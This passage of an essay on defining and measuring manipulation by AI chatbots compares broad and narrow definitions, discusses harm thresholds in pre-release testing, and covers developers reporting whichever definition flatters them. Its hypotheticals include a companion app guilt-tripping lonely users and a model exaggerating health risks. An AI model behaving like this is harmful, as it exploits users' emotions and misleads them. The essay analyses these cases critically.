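Researchers would do better with the broad definition. If they read a random sample of 510 of the 51,000 conversations it covers, they can expect to find about ten objectionable ones and learn what these look like. With the narrow definition, they would never see the 600 objectionable conversations it misses, however many of the flagged ones they read. But if the company blocked everything the broad definition covers, it would interrupt 50 harmless conversations for each objectionable one, compared with two or three under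 the narrow definition.

A harm condition creates the opposite problem when a developer tests a model before release. A two-week trial of the companion app can't show what a year of guilt-inducing farewells would do to a lonely person. If manipulation requires actual harm, the developer will have to record that it found no manipulation. It could count expected harm instead, as Google DeepMind's threshold does, but its finding would then rest on a prediction, which is easier to dispute than a transcript.

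A 2012 Facebook experiment suggests what such a test could miss. For a week, the company altered the feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative posts themselves. It would be hard to show that this significantly harmed any one user. But as Sunstein recounts, the experiment caused widespread alarm because people saw that a platform could manipulate its users' feelings. A test before release ought to detect that kind of power before anyone uses it to do harm.

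Legal definitions make poor rules for models because a lot of bad behaviour has to stay legal. A state that punished every guilt trip would have to police private conversations, so it makes sense for legislators to require significant harm. A developer can hold its own models to a higher standard. If it trained them only to comply with Article 5, they could exaggerate health risks to anyone the exaggeration would help. Rules for models can also make poor laws. Anthropic's test of whether an emotional appeal is accurate and relevant works reasonably well as guidance for a model that can consider the details of a conversation, but a company facing a large fine could fairly complain that it couldn't predict how a court would apply the test. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to strict rules, but grant that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify.

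### Choosing the flattering definition

If research, model rules and law each have their own definition, a developer can pick whichever one makes it look best. The company with a million conversations a day could truthfully report that 5.1% of them contained manipulation under the broad definition, or that 0.14% did under the narrow one. By switching from the broad definition to the narrow one between reports, it could appear to have greatly reduced manipulation even if its chatbot hadn't changed.

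The usual reply is that each report should state its definition. This helps a reader see, for example, that the 0.14% includes only threats and false statements and so leaves out the companion app's guilt trips. But people tend to repeat a percentage without its definition. Even readers who see the definition can't tell from it whether the company tried five definitions and published the lowest result.

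A developer could deal with that by announcing its definition before testing and keeping it for the next model. If it had good reason to change the definition, it could report results under both for a while. Better still, it could let outside researchers apply their own definitions to a sample of conversations, if the users agreed. Requiring everyone to use one definition wouldn't remove the temptation, since a company could still choose which conversations to test or how strong an appeal to guilt has to be to count.

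A company can also give a false impression when its tests don't match its rules. Suppose its rules forbid guilt trips, but its tests look only for false statements. The companion app could then pass every test even if it guilt-tripped users each time they said goodnight. To avoid this, the definition used in testing has to cover everything the rules forbid, and preferably more, because a broader definition may catch kinds of manipulation that the people who wrote the rules didn't anticipate.
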